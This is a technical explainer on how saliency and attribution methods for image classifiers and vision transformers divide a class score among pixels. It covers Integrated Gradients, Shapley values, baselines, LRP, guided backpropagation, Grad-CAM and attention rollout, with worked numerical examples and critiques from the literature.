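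$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 t^2\, dt = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 2t^2\, dt = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

For a real network, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(\bar{x} + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - \bar{x})\Big)$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to the score difference, and to increase $m$ if they don't. For $x_1x_2^2$, 20 steps give a total of 1.076 instead of 1, and 300 steps give 1.005. The check takes little compute, but it would miss errors in individual pixels' attributions that cancel out.

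Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that the original completeness proof assumed too little about kinks, the points where a network's score has no derivative. They prove completeness for networks whose score cannot change faster than some fixed rate and has a derivative at almost every point of the path. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which a pooling step computes, can break the second condition. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two pixels are always equal, so the function has no derivative anywhere on the path. The attribution also jumps between images on either side of this path. At (1, 0.999) the first pixel gets all the credit, and at (0.999, 1) the second one does. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that kinks can make attributions this sensitive to the image, while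 a limit on how fast the gradient changes also limits how fast the attributions change. So averaging along a path does not guarantee stability, although Integrated Gradients was harder to disturb than plain gradients in the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues.

Dividing the score against a baseline doesn't remove the softmax objection either. Adding the same function to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but by linearity it adds that function's pixel attributions to every class's map. Explaining a probability instead of a score avoids this, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan define their method for an output between 0 and 1.

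### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper in game theory on dividing a joint gain or cost among several players. For images, the players are pixels. A coalition $T$ is a set of pixels that keep their values from the photograph while all the others take the baseline's values. Let $v(T)$ be the network's score for that patchwork. With $N$ the set of all $n$ pixels, the share of pixel $i$ is

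$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n - |T| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

Suppose we start with the baseline and paste in the photograph's pixels one at a time, in random order. A pixel's Shapley value is the change in the score when it is added, averaged over all the orders. The effect of removing a single pixel from the photograph is the change it makes when it is added last, so it is one of the cases in this average. In the two-ear classifier at (1, 1), whichever ear is added first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each ear's average is one half.

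This is impossible to compute exactly for the pixels of a photograph because there are too many coalitions. A 224-by-224 picture has 50,176 pixels and therefore $2^{50{,}176}$ coalitions. Sampling a few orders reduces the computation, but each order still takes one run of the network per pixel, whereas Integrated Gradients needs only 20 to 300 gradient computations in total.

SHAP, a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, makes the calculation manageable by estimating Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. For images, users usually merge the pixels into regions first. Twelve regions have only 4,096 coalitions, so a computer can try them all. With 50 regions there are about $10^{15}$, and sampling is necessary. The Kernel SHAP version treats the problem as a regression. It describes each of the sampled patchworks by a list of $M$ ones and zeros for the regions that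 are present or absent, then fits a linear function of those numbers to the scores. A patchwork with $k$ regions present gets the weight

$$\frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{k}\, k\, (M - k)}$$

and the fit must be exact for the full photograph and the baseline. If the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients are the Shapley values. With 12 regions, a patchwork that shows one region gets about 250 times the weight of one that shows six.

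Merging pixels into regions reduces computation, but it also changes how the score is divided. For example, take $f = x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a black baseline. Treated separately, the pixels get one third each. If pixels 1 and 2 form a region, that region gets one half instead of two thirds, because there are now two players and the score is zero unless both are present. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe a similar effect in Deep SHAP, which divides the score layer by layer. If a network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, Deep SHAP gives them a quarter each and $x_3$ a half. If the network multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets the half, even though the function is the same. Deep SHAP therefore violates implementation invariance and, in this example, symmetry.

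### Two complete answers to the same question

For $f = x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 1), pasting in either pixel alone leaves the score at 0, and whichever arrives second adds 1. The Shapley values are one half each, where Integrated Gradients gave one third and two thirds. Both divisions are complete. Other small functions divide the two methods as well:

| Score and image, black baseline | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
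|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 1) | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (0.9, 0.3) | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1) | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |

For any product of powers, Integrated Gradients divides the score in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it evenly. In $x_1^{100}x_2$, Integrated Gradients gives the first pixel 100/101 of the credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, consider the even split naive and the proportional one fairer, because the first pixel takes part in 100 of the 101 multiplications. However, blackening either pixel reduces the score to zero, so by that measure they are equally necessary.

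The disagreement comes from the intermediate images. The Shapley value uses each pixel only at its two extremes, and since $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, it gives the same attributions for $x_1x_2^2$ as for $x_1x_2$. Integrated Gradients uses dimmer versions of the whole photograph, where the exponent matters. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the first method turns into the second if each pixel's change from black is split into $m$ equal steps and the Shapley value is computed with every step as a player. For $x_1x_2^2$, the second pixel's share is then $(4m - 1)/6m$. This is 0.5 for one step, 0.583 for two and 0.65 for ten, and it approaches the Integrated Gradients answer of two thirds as $m$ grows.

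A user who wants to know about objects that are either present or absent has some reason to prefer changing each pixel from black to its original value in one step. But this produces images with pixels from the photograph scattered among black ones, which may look nothing like the training images. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan suspected that this could distort the attributions. Faded versions of the photograph look more natural, though very dark ones are not typical either.

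### Do the axioms single out one method?

Papers and software often justify a method as the only one that satisfies certain axioms. For the Shapley value, this is a theorem. On the functions $v$ that give a number to each coalition, it is the only division that satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and dummy.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) outlines a short proof. It starts with a game that has value 1 if every player in a set $U$ is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $U$ get zero by the dummy axiom, those inside get equal shares by symmetry, and completeness makes each share $1/|U|$. Every $v$ is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the shares for every $v$.

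The theorem is about $v$, but the user has a network $f$, so someone has to decide what score each coalition gets. Sundararajan and Najmi show that researchers have done this in several ways. They can fill in the absent pixels from a single baseline, average over many baselines, or use the conditional version, which averages the score over images that match the photograph on the pixels that are present.

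The conditional version satisfies the axioms for $v$ but can break them for $f$. In one of their examples, a model computes $y^2$ and ignores a second feature, $x$. Nearly all the data have $x = 1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2, but in one rare case $x = y = 5$. There, knowing $x$ reveals $y$, so the two features get 11.25 each. They also found that in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven. In an image classifier, this could mislead anyone checking for spurious features, by giving credit to a watermark that the network ignores just because it tends to appear with the class.

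SHAP's uniqueness claim had another gap because it treated the symmetry condition as redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample in which the pixels of $x_1x_2x_3$ are always added in the same order. The last pixel then gets all the credit, yet the other conditions hold. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restores a symmetry condition and proves uniqueness.

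The original argument for Integrated Gradients relied on two claims that turned out to be false as stated. The first is that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. The second is that the straight path is the only path that preserves symmetry.

For the first step, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan borrowed a theorem by Friedman about sharing costs. As Lundstrom and colleagues point out, the theorem assumes that serving more demand never lowers the cost and that nobody's share is negative. Neither assumption carries over to image classifiers, because class scores can fall as well as rise and pixels can count against a class. Without these assumptions, methods that use paths on which a pixel's value reverses direction also satisfy the axioms. Adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, rules them out. It requires that if no step from the baseline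 towards the photograph lowers the score, no pixel gets a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom are exactly the averages over paths on which no pixel's value reverses direction. Integrated Gradients uses one such path, and the Shapley value averages over $n!$ of them, one for each order of the pixels.

Lerma and Lucas disproved the second step by constructing a path that is straight when two pixels have the same values and bends otherwise. Symmetry only constrains pixels with the same values, so this path satisfies it, though they see no practical reason to use it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument by adding affine scale invariance, which requires the shares to stay the same when a pixel's units change, for example from a 0-to-1 scale to 0-to-255. The straight path is the only single path that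 also meets this requirement.

Affine scale invariance is easy to accept, because changing the units should not change the explanation. The requirement that a method use only one path is harder to justify. The main argument for it is that it saves computing time, and if averages over paths are allowed, the Shapley value satisfies all the same axioms.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give uniqueness results that do not assume a single path. One uses the proportionality axiom, which requires the shares to be proportional to the inputs when $f$ depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. This axiom gives 180 and 36 for $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ in the table. It makes sense for investors who put money into the same fund, but they concede that it looks less natural for a machine-learning model. Sundararajan and Najmi had proposed a similar result, which Lundstrom and colleagues showed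 to be false without a further axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one attribution method is best for every purpose.

### Choosing the baseline

These axioms don't determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend one that contains no signal and scores near zero, such as a black image. A low score is not enough, because someone could alter a photograph imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the alteration.

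With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives a black pixel no credit, whatever the network does with it, because the formula multiplies by $x_i - \bar{x}_i$, which is zero for that pixel. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, where the black pixels may well be what the network recognises. The Shapley value with a black baseline has the same problem, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing.

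The baseline also affects the sign of a pixel's share. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the score at a constant rate $w$, and the pixel's brightness is 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its share is $0.4w$ against a black baseline and $-0.6w$ against a white one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied Integrated Gradients with a black baseline to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. They found that the attributions picked out lesions in the retina, positive around the edges and negative inside, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. They may be right, but the signs might have been different with a white baseline.

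*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, treats the baseline as a setting that encodes what it means for a feature to be missing. A linear score, $f = \sum_i w_i x_i$, makes the differences between the options easy to see. Averaged over any collection of baselines, the share of pixel $i$ is $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and the average baseline value at that position. This gives:

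| Baseline | Share of pixel $i$ in a linear model | Pixels with no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Black | $w_i x_i$ | Black ones |
| White | $w_i(x_i - 1)$ | White ones |
| Average of black and white | $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$ | Mid-grey ones |
| Random pixels, averaged over many draws | $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$ | Mid-grey ones |
| Blurred copy of the photograph | $w_i(x_i - \text{blurred value})$ | Those that match their surroundings |
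| Photograph plus random noise, averaged | 0 | All |
| Training images, averaged | $w_i(x_i - \text{training average})$ | Those at the training average |

Each option still has a blind spot, but in a different place. With a single baseline, such as black or the blurred copy, any pixel that matches the baseline gets exactly zero credit in every network. A blurred baseline would give credit to the blackbird's outline but not to the middle of its wing, where all the pixels are the same black. When attributions are averaged over several baselines, a pixel equal to the baselines' average is certain to get zero credit only in a linear model, because in other networks the contributions from the different paths need not cancel. Averaging over black and white, which a TensorFlow tutorial recommends, gives the blackbird's pixels half the credit they would get against white alone, because they get none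 against black.

Adding noise to a photograph usually changes a real network's score, so the noisy copy may be a more useful baseline than it looks in the table. The shares then add up to that change. Explaining the change may be reasonable, but it is a much narrower question than why the photograph looks like a bird.

Erion and colleagues object that plain black and white images are unlike anything in the training data. Their method, Expected Gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the training images. Lundstrom and colleagues show that completeness carries over in a modified form:

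$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(\bar{X})\big]$$

where $\bar{X}$ is a random training image. The shares now explain why this photograph scores higher than an average one. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that Expected Gradients often gives too much credit to irrelevant background. The images along the way are not natural either, since halfway between two photographs lies a double exposure.

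*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in absent features when computing Shapley values: draw them at random from the data (random filling), draw them to fit the features present (conditional filling), or follow the causal structure of the data. Sarpong and Commey note that random and conditional filling agree only when the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels never are. Conditional filling would replace a hidden ear with a plausible ear, but it needs a good model of what images look like.

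Using exact matches from the training data instead does not work, because once a few pixel values are fixed, hardly any other training photograph matches all of them. For a photograph in the training set, almost any small set of pixels is then enough to determine the full score, so every pixel gets nearly the same share. Sundararajan and Najmi found that accepting approximate matches reduces this problem but makes the attributions depend on how close a match has to be.

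It may be better to choose the baseline to fit the question. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant, who probably wants to know about things they can change. Setting the baseline's age equal to the applicant's removes age from the explanation. Similarly, one could compare a photograph of a cow with the same field without the cow. All the credit would go to the cow, which is right if the question is what the cow adds, but the map could not show that the network relies on the grass.

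### Changing the path

Some methods change the path from the baseline to the photograph instead of the baseline itself. Blur Integrated Gradients, by Xu and colleagues, starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it, which avoids adding anything foreign, such as a black background.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), by Kapishnikov and colleagues, addresses the noise that builds up along the straight path, which changes every pixel together. Their path depends on the network and brings in the least important pixels first. In their flower pot example, the map has less noise outside the pot. As with SmoothGrad, a cleaner background makes the map more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

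Letting the path depend on the network can also break linearity. The averages over paths that Lundstrom and colleagues describe use the same paths for every network. A guided path that never doubles back still satisfies completeness, dummy and non-decreasing positivity, so by their theorem it cannot also satisfy linearity. *Guided Integrated Gradients* does prove a limited form of symmetry, in which two symmetric pixels get equal shares if their values are equal at every point of the path.

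*Local Path Integration for Attribution* mentions a more general objection from a 2019 paper by Srinivas and Fleuret, that path methods can produce counter-intuitive maps because they mix in the network's behaviour at other inputs. In the two-ear classifier, each ear's half share at (1, 1) comes entirely from slopes at dimmer images. Using those slopes makes the method useful when the score saturates, but in a deep network the dimmer images may activate filters that play no part in classifying the photograph.

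### Dividing the score among neurons

The same integral can divide the score among a network's internal units. Let $H_j(x)$ be the activation of neuron $j$ in some layer, and let $G$ be the rest of the network, so that $f(x) = G(H(x))$. By the chain rule, the part of pixel $i$'s attribution that passes through neuron $j$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{i,j} = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial H_j}\,\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

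Summing these over all the neurons in the layer gives back $\mathrm{IG}_i$. Summing them over all the pixels gives the neuron's share of the score, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call its conductance. Lundstrom and colleagues sum them over a chosen patch of pixels to find the neurons responsible for one highlighted area.

They tried this on a photograph of two traffic lights, using ResNet-152, a convolutional network. They ranked the neurons of one convolutional layer by their shares for a box around the right-hand light, and set the top 1% to zero. The network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the positive attributions moved from the right-hand light to the left-hand one. When they instead removed the top 1% by conductance for the whole image, confidence fell to 0.939 and the attributions scattered. This is only one photograph, but the ranking for the box seems to have found neurons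 specific to the right-hand light. The small changes in confidence show that a neuron's share may be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. The network could still recognise a traffic light from the left-hand one, just as the two-ear classifier can still recognise a dog from one ear.

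## Tracing evidence back through the layers

Integrated Gradients divides the class score among the pixels by running the network on dozens of faded copies of the photograph. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method that runs the network once, only on the original photograph. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) then passes the score backwards from layer to layer, dividing it at every neuron until it reaches the pixels.

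### Relevance propagation

A neuron's relevance is the part of the score that LRP credits to it. The output neuron starts with the whole score, $f(x)$. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, and each of those adds up what it receives. The total stays the same in every layer:

$$f(x) = \cdots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \cdots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

This conservation rule leaves open how a neuron should divide its relevance. Suppose neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds neuron $j$ through the weight $w_{ij}$. It then contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to the sum $z_j$ that neuron $j$ computes. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

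$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

Take a neuron with inputs (1, 2), weights (3, −1) and relevance 1. The contributions are 3 and −2, so the output is 1, and the basic rule gives the inputs 3 and −2. Another common rule ignores negative contributions and gives them 1 and 0. Both pairs add up to 1, and so do the results of several other rules:

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
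| Basic | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Stabilised: adds 0.1 to the denominator | 2.73 | −1.82 | 0.91 |
| Gamma: multiplies positive weights by 1.25 first | 2.14 | −1.14 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta: twice the positive shares minus the negative shares | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Positive-only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absolute size: ignores the signs | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The basic rule can produce very large relevance values when contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight were −1.49, the output would be 0.02, and a relevance of 1 would be split into 150 and −149. The stabilised rule prevents this by adding a small constant to the denominator, but the constant absorbs some of the relevance. The other rules mostly aim for cleaner maps. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, use the gamma rule, which gives positive weights more influence. They note that this removes noise but introduces a bias towards positive evidence.

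Bach and colleagues warned from the start that conservation alone does not make a division of relevance meaningful. Their counterexample, the absolute-size rule, conserves relevance but gives the second input credit for an output that this input lowered.

Nishankar and colleagues cite an analysis by Li and colleagues which found that each LRP rule has a built-in baseline, even though LRP never uses a second image. The analysis also found that changing this baseline changes which evidence gets the credit.

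Ancona and colleagues, among others, showed that in a network made only of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the basic rule gives exactly the derivative times the input. In the example, multiplying the derivatives 3 and −1 by the inputs 1 and 2 gives 3 and −2. The rule therefore has the same problem with saturation. The two-ear classifier, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, can be written with a single ReLU as $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$. At the image (1, 1) the ReLU is off, so the score comes entirely from the constant 1 and both pixels get zero relevance. Conservation holds only if the constants, or biases, count as recipients of relevance, and here the bias receives all of it.

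DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, fixes this by bringing back the baseline. It runs the network on both the photograph and a baseline image and records how much each activation changes between the two. On the backward pass, it replaces the derivatives used in ordinary backpropagation with the change in output divided by the change in input. Between black and (1, 1), the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is one half. Each pixel then gets half the score, as with Integrated Gradients, but DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. Because it works layer by layer, its attributions can depend on how the network arranges its computation, as Deep SHAP's did.

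### Guided backpropagation

Two older methods change how the backward pass treats ReLUs. The ordinary gradient passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit was active on the photograph. Deconvolution, from Zeiler and Fergus, passes the signal back only if the signal itself is positive, whether or not the unit was active. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues proposed in 2014, requires both conditions. Its maps are sharp and look like line drawings of the object.

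Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the maps look like the object because they are partly copies of the photograph. They analysed a network with a convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, using random weights, so the network had learned nothing for a map to explain. They proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation still returns approximately the input image, whichever class is chosen.

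The reason is visible in the formula for one small patch $y$ of the image. If $w_i$ is filter $i$ and $V_i$ is the weight of the class score on that filter's output, the guided map at the patch is

$$\sum_i \max(V_i, 0)\;\mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]\; w_i$$

The second factor keeps only filters that respond to the patch, which are those that resemble it at least slightly. The first factor ensures that the sum never subtracts these filters. The filters are otherwise random, so their differences average out and leave what they have in common, which is the patch. The ordinary gradient keeps the sign of $V_i$, so it adds some filters and subtracts others, and the resemblance cancels too. Its map of a random network is therefore noise, as it should be.

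Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand small filters (3 by 3 pixels with three colours) are enough to recover the image to within an error of 0.1. Deconvolution on its own gives noise in the random network, because it passes signals back through filters that did not respond. Adding max-pooling makes it behave much like guided backpropagation, since pooling mostly selects positions where the filter did respond.

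The proof does not carry over directly to trained networks, whose filters are far from random. But Nie and colleagues also tested a trained VGG-16 on a photograph of a tabby cat. When they switched to randomly chosen classes, the gradient map changed a great deal and the other two maps hardly changed at all. Similarly, Adebayo and colleagues found that randomising the weights of later layers barely changes guided backpropagation maps.

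### What positive-only rules lose

LRP's positive-only rule has a related defect with a different cause. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, point out that the rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries at each layer. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices tends towards a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector. The class being explained affects only the input to this product, so it has almost no influence on the map.

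A small example shows how fast this happens. Suppose that each layer has two neurons and that relevance moves down through the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The explanation for "cat" starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, (1, 0), and the explanation for "dog" starts with all of it on the second, (0, 1). One layer down, they are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). After five layers, the two explanations are almost identical, at (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430). In a real network, the matrices differ between layers and depend on the photograph, so the map still shows something about the image, but it is nearly the same for every class.

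Sixt and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Methods with the problem scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. They also replaced the relevances at a late layer with pairs of random vectors and passed both vectors in each pair back to the early layers. With the positive-only rule, the two vectors then pointed in almost exactly the same direction, even in the six-layer network. The vectors also converged to varying degrees with most of the other altered rules they tried, including the alpha-beta rule in its usual setting.

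The basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT were the exceptions. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed in the same way as the other methods. They had predicted this result from the theory, which is good evidence that their explanation is correct.

Some users of LRP apply the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. In VGG-16 this made the maps depend on the class again, but only coarsely. The later layers could change how bright a region was, but not which details stood out within it. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed these problems because the standard test images show a single object, so nobody has reason to request a map for a second class. They also acknowledge that the problem may not matter for some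 uses, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where low-level features already predict the disease and the scan contains no competing features.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) views these maps more favourably, arguing that they represent the input information used in the decision rather than scores of the inputs. That may be right, and such a map could still help someone notice a watermark. But a user who wants to know why the network chose "cat" over "dog" needs a map that differs between the two.

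### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping (CAM) avoids most of the backward pass by stopping at the last convolutional layer. It works for networks that average each of this layer's activation maps over all positions and then apply a single fully connected layer. If $A^f_d$ is the activation of filter $f$ at position $d$, out of $D$ positions, and $w^f_c$ is the weight of class $c$ on that filter, the class score (leaving out the bias) is

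$$S_c = \sum_f w^f_c \left(\frac{1}{D}\sum_d A^f_d\right) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d \left(\sum_f w^f_c A^f_d\right)$$

The second expression gives the same score but reorders the additions into a sum over positions. The term in the last brackets is the CAM heatmap, which software then stretches to the size of the photograph.

Many networks do not have this structure and so have no single weight per filter. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, substitutes the average of the derivatives over all positions:

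$$\alpha^f_c = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^f_d}, \qquad M_d = \max\left(0,\; \sum_f \alpha^f_c A^f_d\right)$$

Grad-CAM's error comes from averaging the derivatives across positions. Suppose one filter has two positions, both with activation 1, and the score is $2A_1$, where $A_1$ is the activation at the first position. The derivatives are 2 and 0, which average to 1, so Grad-CAM's map is (1, 1). The second position is as bright as the first although it has no effect on the score. The same error, on a larger scale, causes the highlights in the dead strip of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network.

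Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, recommend multiplying each activation by its own derivative, without averaging:

$$M_d = \sum_f \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^f_d}\, A^f_d$$

In the example, this gives (2, 0). If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the derivatives are just that layer's weights, and the values in the HiResCAM map sum to the class score minus the bias. In networks that average over positions first, such as ResNet-50, the derivatives are the same at every position, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map after rescaling. The difference matters for networks like VGG-16, which don't have this averaging step.

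VGG-16 also has several fully connected layers, so HiResCAM's guarantee does not hold for it. HiResCAM still leaves a dead strip blank, because the derivatives there are zero. But it again multiplies a derivative by an activation, so it can miss evidence when the score saturates.

On PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, Grad-CAM's highlights were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's. In one case, Grad-CAM's map suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM's map showed that other parts of the picture had also contributed. Many people would probably have preferred the Grad-CAM map because it covered only the plant.

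All three methods also assume, when the map is stretched over the image, that the activation at each position depends on the pixels it covers. For a 224-by-224 photograph, the last layer often has only 7 by 7 positions, so each one covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The stretched map credits those pixels, but the activation may depend on pixels well outside the square. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) investigated this by adjusting a photograph step by step until the activations at one position disappeared, then checking which pixels had changed. In ResNet-101, some positions depended on a small area such as a bear's ear, while others depended on much of the bear and the background behind it. In deep face-recognition networks, positions at the top of the map depended on the centre of the face.

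This evidence consists mainly of example images, and the adjustments may miss pixels that matter. But the underlying point is hard to dispute, because each convolution widens the area that an activation can depend on. A CAM map can divide the score exactly among positions in the last layer and still mislead someone who reads it as dividing the score among pixels.

### Attention in vision transformers

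In each attention head of a vision transformer, the class token takes in a weighted average of vectors from all the patches. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they are easy to display as a heatmap over the image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) cites several studies arguing that such maps give little or no insight into the decision.

Suppose one attention head gives two patches, A and B, a weight of 0.5 each. At full weight, the vector from A would add 2 to the "dog" score and the vector from B would add nothing. The score is therefore 1, all of it from A, yet the attention map shows the two patches as equally bright. The map also looks the same for "cat", because the weights do not depend on the class. B lowers the score by taking weight from A, which the map does not show. Without B, A would get all the weight and the score would rise to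 2.

Real transformers have many layers, and by the later ones each patch's vector already contains information from the others. Attention rollout, by Abnar and Zuidema (2020), tries to account for this by multiplying the attention matrices of all the layers together. It first averages each matrix $A_l$ with the identity matrix, because every layer also copies its input forward:

$$\text{Rollout} = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)$$

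Rollout still does not account for what the vectors contain or which class the user asks about. It also multiplies matrices without negative entries, like those Sixt and colleagues studied, so it may lose information in a similar way in a deep transformer.

Chefer and colleagues made the map depend on the class. They compute a relevance for each attention weight with LRP and multiply it by the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight. They then set negative products to zero, average over the heads, add the identity matrix and multiply the layers' matrices together as in rollout. In the example, the derivative of the "dog" score with respect to B's weight is zero, so the map for "dog" no longer highlights B. Because the method discards negative products, the map cannot show evidence against a class.

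AttnLRP (2024) extends relevance propagation to the whole transformer. The difficulty is that attention multiplies two quantities, the weights and the patches' vectors, that both depend on the image. AttnLRP gives each of them half of the relevance. The half that goes to the weights continues back through the softmax that produced them. If $u_i$ is the raw attention score of patch $i$ before the softmax, $s_i$ its weight after it, and $R_i$ the relevance of that weight, the raw score gets

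$$u_i\left(R_i - s_i \sum_k R_k\right)$$

In the two-patch example, the vectors receive 0.5 for A and 0 for B, and so do the attention weights. If both raw scores are 1, they receive 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B, which correctly marks B as lowering the "dog" score. But these two values sum to zero, so half of the total relevance is lost. They also depend on an arbitrary constant, since raising both raw scores to 2 doubles their relevance without changing the attention weights.

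An alternative, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the vectors. This gives A the full score of 1 and B nothing. It conserves relevance better, but the map no longer shows B's effect on the score.

Nishankar and colleagues found that AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the total relevance, compared with 0.82 for CP-LRP. The same paper elsewhere describes AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance, which is hard to reconcile with this result. On one standard transformer, however, AttnLRP's highlights fell on the object more often than CP-LRP's.

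*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) favours CP-LRP for a different reason. In language models, CP-LRP's relevances agreed better than AttnLRP's with the effect of deleting one word at a time. The paper also found that AttnLRP's half-and-half split violates implementation invariance, as Deep SHAP does, because the division of $x_1x_2x_3$ depends on which two inputs the network multiplies first. The comparison might come out differently for images, but the problem with the split is mathematical and applies to any transformer.

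For transformers, "LRP" can refer to different rules in different papers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the fully connected blocks in between.

### Newer transformer designs

Many recent transformers lack the plain structure these methods assume. Swin restricts attention to small windows, which leaves rollout undefined. EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a linear operation that needs less compute. Nishankar and colleagues report that Grad-CAM's brightest pixel on this model landed on the object less often than a randomly placed point would.

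HiLRP breaks every architecture down into four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two quantities that depend on the image, normalisation, and rearrangement. Each kind has one relevance rule, so a new architecture that uses only these four needs no new rules.

Normalisation shows what such a rule does. The score $x_1/(x_1 + x_2)$ is 0.5 at (1, 1). Scaling both inputs by the same positive factor leaves it unchanged, and for any function with this property, the products of each input and its derivative add up to zero. Here the products are 0.25 and −0.25. In a deep network, a normalisation layer without a special rule can therefore reduce the total relevance to zero. The resulting map may still be brightest on the object, so a user would see nothing wrong. HiLRP treats the denominator as a constant, which gives 0.5 and 0 and restores the total to 0.5. Like CP-LRP, it does this by ignoring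 a real effect, in this case that raising $x_2$ lowers the score.

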